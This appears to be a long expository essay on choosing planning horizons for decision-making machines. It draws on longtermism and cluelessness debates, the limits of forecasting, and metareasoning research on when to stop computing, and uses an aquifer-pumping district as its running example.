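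*HaM-World* (2026) changed only the planning horizon of trained systems on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the usual six, and planning took more than three times as long. The battery schedulers showed the same trade-off, earning less when they relied on distant price forecasts.

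These results suggest that a designer could measure how well the model predicts the next step and set the horizon accordingly. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, gives a reason to distrust this procedure. He tested three versions of a world model in a simulation of two rooms joined by a door. The largest one-step prediction error among them was about seven times the smallest.

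When the goal was 25 frames away in the recorded data, the more accurate versions reached it more often. When it was 100 frames away, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin, and the two more accurate ones finished further from the goal than random actions did. The results come from one simple environment and one training run per version, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful, but they are enough to show that a designer should test long plans directly instead of relying on the accuracy of single steps.

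### What this can justify

For a given model, data set and γ_eval, the best planning γ is the one with the smallest planning loss. This makes Ben's defence testable. He should be able to show that a 19-year horizon leads to better decisions than a 30-year one, judged over the full period that matters to the district. Without that comparison, an engineer can't claim that the research supports the choice.

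Ben can't use the method to choose γ_eval, which Jiang and colleagues take as given by the problem. How much later welfare should count remains an ethical question. If Dora chose γ_eval, even a perfect model would give her no reason to look past year 19. Someone who gives every future year full weight, with no end date, has a γ_eval of 1. The bias in the bound is then infinite for any lower γ, so they can't use the bound to choose a horizon.

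The available data may also leave out the consequences that matter most. Suppose the district has records from ten good years of free pumping. Cross-validation would divide those years into three parts, none of which would include an empty aquifer, so a policy of free pumping would pass every test. More records from the same ten years would reduce the random error, but they wouldn't show what happens in year 11. Even a perfect model might not help predict some distant consequences, because the world may be too unpredictable.

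We also learn little about permanent damage from the experiments. In the random problems, every action could lead to five of the ten states, so the machine could never get stuck in a single bad state. This probably helps explain why such short horizons worked well, since foreseeing a mistake matters less when the machine can soon recover from it.

An average can hide a rare disaster even when the tests include one. Suppose 100 districts switch from a long planning horizon to a short one. Ninety-nine gain 1 unit each because they no longer act on faulty distant forecasts, and one loses 80 units because its aquifer collapses. The average is a gain of 0.19 units. A trial in 20 randomly chosen districts would have an 80% chance of missing the collapse. A trial in all 100 would include it, but because the average is still positive, the trial's designers would notice the collapse only if they looked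 at the individual results.

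## Choosing the horizon from the limits of prediction

Even if Ben's groundwater model were as good as a model can be, he could still say that nobody knows what the valley will be like in 40 years, and that a machine should count consequences only as far ahead as anyone can foresee them.

There is a good argument for choosing the horizon from the limits of prediction. Let D(t) be the expected value of one option in year t minus that of another. The first option is better overall exactly if D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is positive. If D(t) is zero in every year after T, the sum up to T is the whole sum, so a machine that stops at T ranks the options just as one with an endless horizon would, and does less computing. The argument doesn't assume that later welfare matters less, so even someone who gives every future year full weight can accept it.

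It is hard to know when D(t) is zero, because it can differ from zero even when the future is unpredictable. The district can't forecast rainfall or crop prices in year 40, so it can't forecast how well off its farmers will be. But it can expect them to be better off with water in the aquifer than without it.

D(t) can also differ from zero when we are unsure which option is better. Pumping leads by 7 units after 19 years, with 41 years left. Suppose Ben knows only that restriction will be either 3 units better or 3 units worse in each of those remaining years. If he gives "better" a 53% chance, restriction has an expected advantage of 0.18 units a year, or 7.4 over the 41 years, which reverses the choice. He can ignore those years only if he thinks the chances are very nearly even. Much of the philosophical debate is about whether having no idea is the same as thinking the chances are even.

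### Ripples and cluelessness

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* traces the worry about prediction to G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Longtermism is roughly the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority" (*Essays on Longtermism*, 2025). Moore thought we can tell how the effects of two actions will differ only over a fairly short time, and that no reasonable person would rely on a forecast of more than a few centuries. He added that we usually think we have acted rationally if we have secured a balance of good within a few years, months or even days. To justify ignoring later effects, he would also need a reason to think they favour neither action.

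The twentieth-century utilitarian J. J. C. Smart compared the effects of an act to ripples on a pond, which die away as they spread. Some effects fade like this, but others multiply. An act that changes when two people meet can change which children they have, and those children have children of their own.

James Lenman used this fact against consequentialism in 2000. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. The bandit couldn't have known, and we are in the same position with almost everything we do. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we hardly ever know which acts are right. Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for having no basis for saying which of two acts has the better long-run consequences.

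In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that everyday acts change who will exist, but he doubts that this usually changes how valuable the future is. The people who are born instead may well live equally good lives.

Greaves divided the problem into two kinds in 2016. Suppose you help someone across a road and hold up the traffic for a few seconds. The delay might eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving the traffic alone. For any such effect of one option, a similar effect of the other is just as likely. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*. In such cases it is reasonable to treat the expected long-run difference as zero, so the argument for a horizon works.

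In *complex cluelessness*, we have reasons to expect an action to do good and reasons to expect it to do harm, but no agreed way to weigh them. Giving out mosquito nets saves children from malaria. It also affects population growth, the economy and how much governments spend on health, and those changes may do good or harm for generations. The reasons on each side aren't symmetric, so we can't assume they cancel out.

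One way to tell the two kinds apart is to improve one option slightly. If the long-run prospects of two health programmes were exactly balanced, adding £1 of benefit to one would make it better than the other. But someone torn between the programmes usually stays torn after the £1 is added, so they can't have thought the two were exactly equal.

A comment on *Far-future effects are the most important determinant* gives the extreme example of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. Climate change may affect their numbers long after 2125, and this could matter far more than anything farming does to them before then, but we may have no idea whether the effect is good or bad. The comment mentions recent proposals to ignore such effects in practice. A rule like that would give a machine a horizon, but the ignored effects may be very large, so the argument that nothing is lost by ignoring them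 no longer applies.

### How far ahead people can predict

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that a simple set of equations could be so sensitive to its starting values that two almost identical runs soon had nothing in common. Such systems are called *chaotic*. If a small error e doubles every τ days, it reaches the largest tolerable size E after

τ · log₂(E / e)

days. With a doubling time of two days and a starting error of 1% of the tolerable size, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add fewer than seven days. Lorenz later argued that better measurement helps even less with the real atmosphere, because errors in the smallest movements of air grow fastest. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at around two weeks.

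This limit applies to the weather on particular days. A forecaster can say that next July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain on a given day that month. The district can likewise estimate how quickly the aquifer will empty if pumping exceeds average rainfall, even though it can't predict next spring's storms.

Political and economic forecasts also get less accurate the further ahead they are made. Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions declined towards chance about five years out, though Tarsney points out that accuracy remained significantly above chance in Tetlock's data. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses.

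This evidence is limited because many old forecasts were vague or gave no probabilities. "Long-term" in these studies also tends to mean ten years or more, and Tarsney knows of no comparable data on forecasts more than a century ahead. Thorstad finds that the few studies covering 20 to 30 years give mixed results, and that most professional forecasters refuse to predict centuries ahead.

We can also ask which past events had lasting effects. Thorstad cites studies of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, which found that half a century later the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found possible exceptions, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but other scholars dispute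 many of these findings. Comparisons between areas can't detect an effect that reached a whole country equally, and Thorstad notes that the atomic bombs helped to end a major war.

How far ahead we can predict therefore depends on what we are predicting. Astronomers can predict some asteroid impacts a century ahead. Tarsney notes that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years, and that it wouldn't have been there otherwise. Few effects that are so easy to predict matter much, but some do. The district may be unable to forecast the price of wheat three years ahead and still know that a collapsed aquifer will hold no water in 300 years. If the whole score had a single cut-off between those dates, it would include wheat prices that the district can't forecast and omit water losses that it can.

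### Effects that fade

An effect often has some chance of disappearing each year, rather than a fixed end date. Suppose a choice affects the district, and each year there is a 10% chance that some event wipes out the effect. The chance that the effect survives for t years is 0.9ᵗ.

| Years from now | Chance that the effect survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 40 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 0.2% |

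If an effect has a 10% chance of ending each year, a benefit that would be worth 100 units in year 20 is worth about 12 in expectation. A discount factor of 0.9 would give the same weights, but here they come from a factual claim about how long the effect lasts.

For the aquifer, the event might be the arrival of a pipeline that gives the district all the water it needs, whether it has pumped freely or restricted pumping. Free pumping scored higher than restriction whenever γ was below about 0.935. So if the pipeline has more than about a 6.5% chance of arriving each year, free pumping is the better choice, even for someone who values year 60 as much as year 1.

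Once the calculation includes the chance that an effect disappears, a further discount for the same uncertainty counts it twice. If a designer multiplied the 12 units by 0.9²⁰ again because "the future is uncertain", only 1.5 would remain, which is the right figure for a benefit 40 years away. This mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose the pipeline has a 3% chance of arriving each year, and restriction is therefore better by 73 units. If the designer adds a 5% discount for uncertainty about the pipeline, the combined factor is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92, and pumping appears better by 11 units.

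An adjustment is appropriate if the machine receives a raw forecast instead of an expected value. Thorstad describes a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing any forecast, we think an option's value is equally likely to be positive or negative, with variance σᵤ². The forecast s equals the true value plus a random error with variance σₑ². If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of the value is s multiplied by

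1 / (1 + σₑ² / σᵤ²)

If the error varies as much as the value itself, we should halve the forecast. If the error variance grows in proportion to the delay t, we should multiply the forecast by 1/(1 + κt), which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. A machine that adjusts forecasts this way might change its choice as a date approaches, but only because its forecasts had improved, so it wouldn't be time-inconsistent.

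This adjustment doesn't produce a cut-off either, because the multiplier never reaches zero. It also moves the estimate towards what we believed before the forecast, which may not be zero. If hydrologists already know that empty aquifers usually do harm, the district should still expect harm when the forecast is very noisy.

The designer may also be unsure how quickly an effect fades. Suppose the yearly risk of losing it is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The effect then has a 45% chance of surviving for 100 years, nearly all of it from the low-risk case. A designer who used the average risk, about 5%, would put the chance at 0.6%. Over long periods, the lowest yearly risk the designer considers possible determines almost all of the remaining weight.

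### Damage that does not fade

An effect fades because something can undo it. A collapsed aquifer cannot refill, so the collapse is an absorbing state, and the full yearly loss continues unless water comes from elsewhere.

Preventing the collapse has a lasting effect only if the aquifer wouldn't soon have collapsed anyway. Tarsney applies this condition generally to influencing the far future. Both the state we aim for and the state we would otherwise have been in have to last. If the rock has a 1% chance of giving way each year from other causes, saving the aquifer now has a 37% chance of still making a difference after 100 years.

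In *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), where contributors to *Essays on Longtermism* introduce their chapters, Toby Ord writes that averting a catastrophe can be very valuable because its short-run effects systematically influence the long run. A comment on *Is the far future irrelevant for moral decision making* similarly recommends avoiding catastrophes whose long-term effects are predictable. These cases avoid much of the problem of cluelessness. If a catastrophe prevents people from existing in 500 years, we know it also prevents whatever they would have done, even if we can't predict what that is.

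Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in the same thread, ask whether the effects of disasters smaller than extinction fade over time. They divide the percentage of future lives a disaster prevents by the percentage of present lives it takes. For extinction, both are 100%, so the ratio is 1. For a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the ratio is also 1 if the population stays a tenth smaller forever, and falls below 1 only if the population at least partly recovers. They examine three population models, and the population does not recover in any of them after a disaster that destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. The effects of a disaster may therefore last even if recovery is possible.

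### Fading over thousands of years

Tarsney uses the same kind of decay to ask whether the far future should guide our choices now. In his example, a charity can spend $1 million either on public health work such as vitamin A supplements, which would save about 333 lives (10,000 years of healthy life), or on research to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity.

Tarsney puts the chance that the research makes the difference between human survival and extinction over the next thousand years at 2 in 100 trillion. He supposes that humanity could improve its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. The charity's $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour. He considers the result very pessimistic.

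After the first thousand years, events can nullify the benefit. Another catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway, or a new intelligent species could have taken our place if we had died out. Let r be the expected number of such events per year.

In his *steady state model*, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. Multiplying this by 2 in 100 trillion gives the research an expected benefit of 0.00012 healthy years per year at first. If the benefit fades at rate r, the total is about 0.00012/r. This exceeds 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, which means less than one nullifying event every 83 million years. This is very demanding, since a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

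In the *cubic growth model*, humanity spreads to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it reaches grows with the cube of time, so the research only needs r to be below 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of that of the public health work.

| r per year | Steady state | Cubic growth | Time to reach 99% of the value, with growth |
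|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
| 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 33,200 | 1 million years |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |

While settlement spreads through the galaxy at a steady pace, the value at stake in year t is roughly proportional to t³ · e^(−rt), which peaks at t = 3/r. With r = 0.0001, the most important year is about 30,000 years into the period the model covers. After that, the value at stake falls because e^(−rt) shrinks faster than t³ grows. Someone who stopped counting after a thousand years because the effect was fading would miss nearly all of its value.

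The horizon in the last column is a result of the model; Tarsney did not choose it in advance. It depends on r, whose value nobody knows. He thinks r is probably below 0.01 but sees no clear reason to rule out values so small that r would hardly matter for trillions of years.

Uncertainty about r favours the research. Suppose we give the growth model a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right and, if it is right, give r a one-in-a-thousand chance of being 0.000001 or less. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health work. But nearly all of this value depends on a one-in-a-million possibility, in addition to the tiny chance that the grant matters at all. Tarsney worries that this is *fanaticism*, letting minuscule probabilities of enormous outcomes decide what we do. He concludes that the case for longtermism probably survives the problem of prediction, but that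 there is some reason to look thousands or millions of years ahead instead of billions.

### Why few choices may reach that far

Thorstad gives three reasons to think that long-run effects decide fewer choices than longtermists suppose.

He calls the first *rapid diminution*. Very large long-run effects may be so improbable that they add little to an option's expected value. If effects followed a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty would be below one in a million. The conclusion depends heavily on this distribution, which Thorstad doesn't claim is always right. Studies of past events can show that lasting effects are rare, but they can't easily distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of a huge effect from a one-in-a-trillion chance.

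*Washing out* is the cancelling of possible good effects by possible bad ones. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her main opponent. Thorstad argues that when we have little evidence, our probabilities should stay close to symmetrical. But a small imbalance can matter a great deal when the stakes are large. If an act has a 50.01% chance of saving a billion future lives and a 49.99% chance of ending as many, its expected benefit is 200,000 lives. Washing out therefore requires either almost perfect symmetry or some rapid diminution as well.

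Thorstad's remaining reason is *option unawareness*. Perhaps there are seventeen children somewhere in the world whose treatment for blindness, on the right days, would greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 doesn't know who they are, so she can only choose among the charities she knows. A machine that searched billions of options would be less limited, but it would also be more likely to pick an option that its model overrated.

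Thorstad's main exception is the Spaceguard Survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. He makes this exception because asteroid orbits are predictable and extinction is permanent. Using the lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹³, he calculates that the survey cost about $7 per future life saved. That figure seems to omit the chance of an impact, which he puts at one in 6,000 per century. Including it gives about $42,000, which is more than the several thousand dollars it costs to save a life today. With a future population of 10¹⁵, the cost would be about $420, so even in this favourable case the comparison depends on a guess about how many people will ever live.

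Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* likewise notes that the standard arguments for longtermism cover only a small set of risks and choices, and that claiming the far future determines nearly every choice goes well beyond those arguments.

Thorstad mentions a stronger view, held by Eric Schwitzgebel, that even everyday acts probably have very large long-run effects, but that their expected value is small because the good and bad possibilities are so evenly matched. The expected value of intended long-run effects can also be small. If an effect has a 99% chance of surviving each century, its chance of surviving for a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so ignoring everything after that would make practically no difference to the evaluation.

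This calculation assumes we know the survival rate. If there is even a 1% chance that the effect becomes permanent once it has survived for a while, that possibility accounts for most of the expected effect after a few tens of thousands of years. To justify a firm cut-off, we would have to be almost certain that nothing we do now can become permanent.

Another argument for a bounded horizon is that if the universe never ends, any act may have endlessly many good and bad effects, and even a small probability of this leaves the act's expected value undefined. A cut-off solves this equally well at 19 years or a trillion, so the argument doesn't favor a short horizon.

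### Acting short-sightedly while caring about the future

Amanda Askell and Sven Neth argue that longtermists may have reason to act much like people who care mainly about the near future. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* summarises their three reasons. The first is *causal diffusion*, in which the effects of an act wash out over time. The second is *epistemic diffusion*, in which the effects may continue but become harder to predict. The third is moral uncertainty. There are more plausible arguments for a positive discount rate than for a zero or negative one, so someone who isn't sure should lean towards a small positive rate.

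The post accepts causal diffusion as a starting assumption but suggests that some acts at turning points in history may escape it. It treats epistemic diffusion as the most convincing. On moral uncertainty, it agrees that humanity as a whole should perhaps discount a little. But because almost everyone else already discounts, it argues that individual longtermists should act as if the rate were zero to bring the overall rate down.

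Moral uncertainty also gives less support to short-sightedness than it seems to. Suppose you think the right rate of pure time preference is equally likely to be zero or 1.5% a year. If you average the weights, welfare in 100 years counts for about 61% as much as welfare today, and welfare in 500 years for just over 50%. The weight never falls below a half, because the zero rate has a probability of one half and gives full weight to welfare at any date. If you averaged the rates instead, you would get 0.75% a year, and the weight after 500 years would be about 2%.

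Both kinds of diffusion are matters of fact, unlike moral uncertainty, so their strength should vary from one act to another. The post recommends studying predictability and washing out for specific acts rather than in general. For the district, this would mean asking how long a year's overpumping affects the aquifer, not how far ahead people can predict.

### When the computation is the obstacle

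Even someone who understood every cause and effect might be unable to work out the consequences. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard to determine whether an event has any chance of happening in a network of propositions linked by probabilities. A rule that we should take costly steps to prevent possible catastrophes but not impossible ones can therefore be hard to apply, because there is probably no fast method that can tell them apart in every case.

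Simulation gives approximate answers, but estimating the probability of rare events takes many runs. Reducing the margin of error by a factor of ten requires about a hundred times as many runs. If one second of computing estimates a probability to within one percentage point, estimating it to within one in a million takes about three years.

Cooper's result is also a worst case, and networks with few links can be easy to work with. Nor is it in itself a reason to choose a short horizon, because the difficulty depends on the number of linked propositions, not the number of years. A model of next year's world economy could be much harder to use than a 500-year model of one asteroid's orbit.

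A stronger objection rests on the proof by Madani and colleagues that no program can always determine whether a partially observed problem with an endless horizon has a policy worth more than a given amount. Any such problem can be given an opening choice between entering it and accepting a sure payment of that amount. A program that could always identify the better choice could also answer the original question, so no general method can always determine which of two acts has the better consequences over an endless future, even given every probability.

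We may not need an endless horizon. If the world is passing through a short period of instability and will then settle into a lasting state, good or bad, we only have to plan until it settles. This approach works well for a danger with a known date and a visible outcome, such as a particular asteroid that will either hit or miss.

Ending the horizon when the world settles works less well if our own actions determine when that happens, or if we can't tell whether it has. Suppose a water district plans for only ten years and gives a high terminal value to a stable aquifer. In year 10, the wells may show the same readings whether the rock is sound or will collapse in year 30. The right terminal value depends on the chance of that collapse, so someone still has to make a long-range prediction. A planner might also prefer to cap every well permanently because that outcome is easy to verify, even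 if careful pumping would leave the district better off.

The terminal value doesn't have to be exact. A hydrologist can often estimate it well enough from the type of rock and the history of similar aquifers, even though no program could do the same for every possible problem.

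## Letting the machine decide how deeply to evaluate

Designers usually choose a horizon before the machine faces a decision. A machine that always looks 19 years ahead does so whether its options are nearly tied or one is obviously best. It could instead estimate, for each decision, whether another calculation is likely to improve its choice enough to justify the extra time and computing. Computer scientists call this *metareasoning*, or reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act.

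Human experts think selectively. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and the computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue evaluated 200 million positions a second and won, but Kasparov played almost as well while evaluating about three a second.

According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that chess programs control their search by the expected benefit of each computation. Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea in the 1980s.

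### The value of computation

Metareasoning treats a computation as an action. It costs something, usually time, and it changes the machine's estimates, which may change what the machine does. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the chosen action, less the cost of computing. If the machine will perform only one more computation c, this is

VOC(c) = E[ highest estimate after c ] − highest estimate now − cost(c)

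where E is the average over the results that c might produce. The machine performs the computation with the highest value and stops when none has a value above zero.

Suppose a machine estimates act A at 10 and act B at 8, and a deeper look at A costs 0.5. There is a 0.2 chance that the look would show A to be worth −10 and a 0.8 chance that it would show 15. In the bad case the machine would switch to B and get 8. The expected result of looking first is

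0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 15 = 13.6

compared with 10 for choosing A at once. The value of looking is 13.6 − 10 − 0.5 = 3.1, so the machine should look.

Suppose the look could only show A to be worth 9 or 10.25, with the same chances. The machine would choose A either way, so it should act at once rather than lose 0.5 by looking. In the earlier case, the whole gain of 3.6 comes from the 0.2 chance of avoiding a loss of 18, because learning that A is worth 15 doesn't change the choice.

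The value of examining one option also depends on the others. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and another is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case. If the only other option is known to be worth 0, the machine should examine the −1.5 or 1.5 option first. If that third option is worth 1 instead, the machine should start with the 0.25 or 1.75 option, because it can choose the third option if the result is 0.25. A designer therefore can't set the right depth for each option separately.

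This reasoning also changes the argument for ignoring distant years. Free pumping leads by 7 units at the aquifer machine's 19-year cut-off. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to the remaining years favouring restriction by 100 units and favouring pumping by 100. The expected difference is zero, so if the machine has to choose now, it loses nothing in expectation by leaving those years out. But a calculation that settled the question would change the choice half the time and gain 93 units when it did, so it would be worth 46.5 units before accounting for the time and computation it takes. Whether any calculation could settle the question depends on the limits of prediction. If the designer has set the value of later years to exactly zero, the machine will calculate that evaluating them is worth nothing and will never do so.

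### When waiting is expensive

How much a computation's delay matters depends on what happens while the machine is computing. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1987) describes a system that has to decide whether to treat an intensive-care patient with worsening breathing. More computation gives a more precise probability of the suspected condition, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls with delay. The product rises at first and then falls, and the system should act at the peak.

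The best method of calculation can depend on urgency. Suppose a rough method gives an answer worth 60 after one minute and a thorough method gives one worth 90 after five. If delay reduces the value by 5% a minute, the rough answer is worth 57 and the thorough one about 70. If the patient gets worse and delay reduces the value by 20% a minute, the answers are worth 48 and about 29. This discount represents harm the patient suffers during the delay, not pure time preference.

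A machine that may stop evaluating at any moment always needs a usable answer ready, which is one reason to use methods such as iterative deepening.

### A short horizon for thinking

The formula above assumes that the next computation will be the last. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this one-step assumption in a program that played the board game Othello and chose its search steps in order of estimated value. It soundly beat a standard minimax program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer of them. But Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption is untenable in general.

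This assumption is a problem because it gives the machine a horizon of one computation. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado and can run simulations of the damage. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. Before any simulation, each city has a 10% chance of severe damage, so not evacuating has an expected penalty of 2 and the manager should evacuate.

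With the starting beliefs that Callaway and colleagues use, one simulation that shows no severe damage lowers the chance of such damage to 5%. Staying then has an expected loss of 1, the same as evacuating. A simulation that shows severe damage only strengthens the case for evacuating. No single simulation can improve the decision, so the one-step rule gives it no value and the machine runs none.

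Two reassuring simulations would lower the chance to 3.3% and the expected cost of staying to 0.67. The machine has an 85.5% chance of getting two, so planning to run both saves 0.285 on average. If each simulation cost 0.1 and the machine ran the second only after a reassuring first, the average net saving would still be about 0.1. A machine using the one-step rule never finds this plan, much as the machine with a five-step window never made the repair.

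Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best possible policy also continues. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early. It works well if each computation improves the decision less than the one before.

### Planning the computations

The obvious remedy is to plan several computations ahead. Hay and colleagues do this by modeling deliberation as a Markov decision process. The state is the list of results so far, and the actions are the available computations plus "stop". Each computation has a reward of −c. Stopping gives a reward equal to the highest estimated value among the real actions.

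This model gives a limit on how long a machine should think. The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from knowing every option's true value without computing anything. On average, the best policy performs at most this value divided by c computations. In the earlier example, if B is certainly worth 8 and A is worth either −10 or 15, perfect information is worth 3.6. With c at 0.5, the machine should perform at most 7.2 computations on average.

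A particular run can still be much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, while another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. If the machine simulates the uncertain option and gets one success and one failure, the results cancel out, leaving it as uncertain as before. If each simulation takes few enough resources, the machine should continue, and this can happen any number of times. Very long runs are increasingly unlikely, and the best policy eventually stops with probability one.

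Solving this new decision process exactly can be far harder than solving the original problem. Callaway and colleagues tested branching plans in which each state has a hidden reward of −1 or 1, and one computation reveals one reward. A plan tree of height 4 has 31 states and 16 paths, so finding the best path is easy once the rewards are known. But each reward may be unknown, known to be −1 or known to be 1, so there are 3³¹, or about 618 trillion, possible states of knowledge. Callaway and colleagues calculated the best policy for trees of heights 2 and 3 and left out larger ones, which would have taken well over six hours.

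Hay and colleagues suggest a compromise called the *blinkered* policy. It considers any number of future computations, but only about one option at a time. In tests with 25 options it did much better than the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change its choice.

They also tested a simpler stopping rule in Go, on a small nine-by-nine board. The program stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against a version that used a standard search method. The researchers chose the threshold by trying different values and counting wins, which a designer can't do for decisions whose worst results would take decades to appear.

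### Learning when to stop

Callaway and colleagues trained a machine on practice problems to learn when to stop computing. The true value of a computation is hard to calculate, but it usually lies between the gain from performing the computation and then acting at once and the gain from perfect information, which are both easier to estimate. The method values each computation at a weighted mixture of these two gains and the gain from perfect information about only the relevant part of the problem, minus a multiple of the computing cost. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the mixture allows for the possibility that more computations will follow. Training adjusts the weights to maximize the average score.

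The table gives average rewards after subtracting a penalty for computation. In the choice problems, the machine picked one option from a set of two to five. In the planning problems, it had to find a path through a tree, and the reward shown is per step of the path.

| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | Not calculated for all trees |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
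| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy reached 99.1% of the best possible score in the choice problems and 98.4% in the two sizes of planning tree where the researchers could calculate the best score. Computing as much as possible was by far the worst policy in both kinds of problem, because the machine kept computing results that couldn't improve its choice enough to justify the computation.

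In the tornado problem, the manager had 24 hours to consider either 10 or 30 cities. Callaway and colleagues compared the learned policy with one that divided the simulations evenly among the cities. The learned policy took a few milliseconds to choose a simulation, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours to run. The learned policy made better evacuation decisions at every simulation length they tried.

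These tests favoured learning because the problems were artificial and resembled the ones the machine had practised on, and the machine had an exact model of how each computation would change its beliefs. The weights also maximise an average score, which can hide a rare disaster caused by stopping too early.

### Who reasons about the metareasoning?

Metareasoning takes time too, so a machine could also decide how much of it to do, and then how much time to spend on that decision. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could choose an amount, or first choose a method for deciding the amount, or choose a way of choosing the method, and so on.

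Engineers stop the regress by designing the top level to need little computation. Horvitz says that designers will have to limit metareasoning by experience or rules of thumb. The learned policy follows a fixed formula when it runs, and its designers do the computation for training in advance. This works in practice, but the designers still had to decide how long to train it and on what problems, and nobody proved those choices were optimal.

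Some theorists look for a mathematical limit to the hierarchy of decisions instead, and count an action as rational if it results from the best way of deliberating. Thorstad objects that real decision makers don't face endless hierarchies, and that these theorists judge an action only by the thinking behind it. He proposes assessing the action and the thinking separately, so a machine could follow a sensible stopping rule and still make the wrong choice.

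### Language models and the price of thinking

Not all planners built from language models use metareasoning. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a language model proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates the value of the resulting states. The designer sets how many steps ahead the agent searches and how many actions it considers at each point. With a depth of three steps and four actions at each point, a full search simulates 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 steps before each real action. A depth of four would take 340. The agent's score includes a small penalty for each step it takes in the world but none for each step it simulates, so an easy decision can use as much computing as a hard one.

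After each attempt at a task, this agent also records short facts, such as where a hazard is, and uses them in later searches. Holt and colleagues found that these facts contributed more to its success than any other part they tested. Better information can therefore help more than a deeper search, and a machine that rations its computing should be able to choose between them.

Developers can also train a model to limit how much it reasons. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, which used a γ just below 1 to favour the faster of two accurate policies, in effect penalises each token of reasoning. With γ = 0.9999 per token, a correct answer that arrives 1,000 tokens later is worth about 90% as much. If the model already has an 80% chance of being right, another 1,000 tokens are worth producing only if they raise that chance above about 88%.

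The penalty for thinking longer is the same for every question. If training scores a wrong sum and wrong advice about an irreversible operation equally, it doesn't teach the model to think longer about the operation. The developer would have to penalize serious mistakes more heavily.

### Considering more beings or looking further ahead

A machine that evaluates moral consequences has to divide its computing between how many beings it considers individually and how far it follows the effects on them. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, in *Bounded Morality*, call these *moral breadth* and *moral depth*. Breadth, b, is the number of beings or groups that the machine represents separately plus the number of connections between them. Depth, H, is the planning horizon. In their simplest model, a computing budget B allows any combination for which

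αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. With all three equal to 1 and a budget of 1,000, a machine with a breadth of 10 can look 99 steps ahead. With a breadth of 100 it can look nine steps ahead, and with a breadth of 500 only one.

One example involves moderating an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the groups. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly, and the score falls as polarisation and disagreement rise.

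| Horizon | Sanction extremists only | Sanction connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Endless | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A machine that looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, a choice that is about 0.32 worse over the endless horizon. Looking ten steps ahead fixes the mistake. But if the machine treats the extremists and the connector as one group to save computation, it can't sanction only the extremists, so it makes the same mistake however far ahead it looks.

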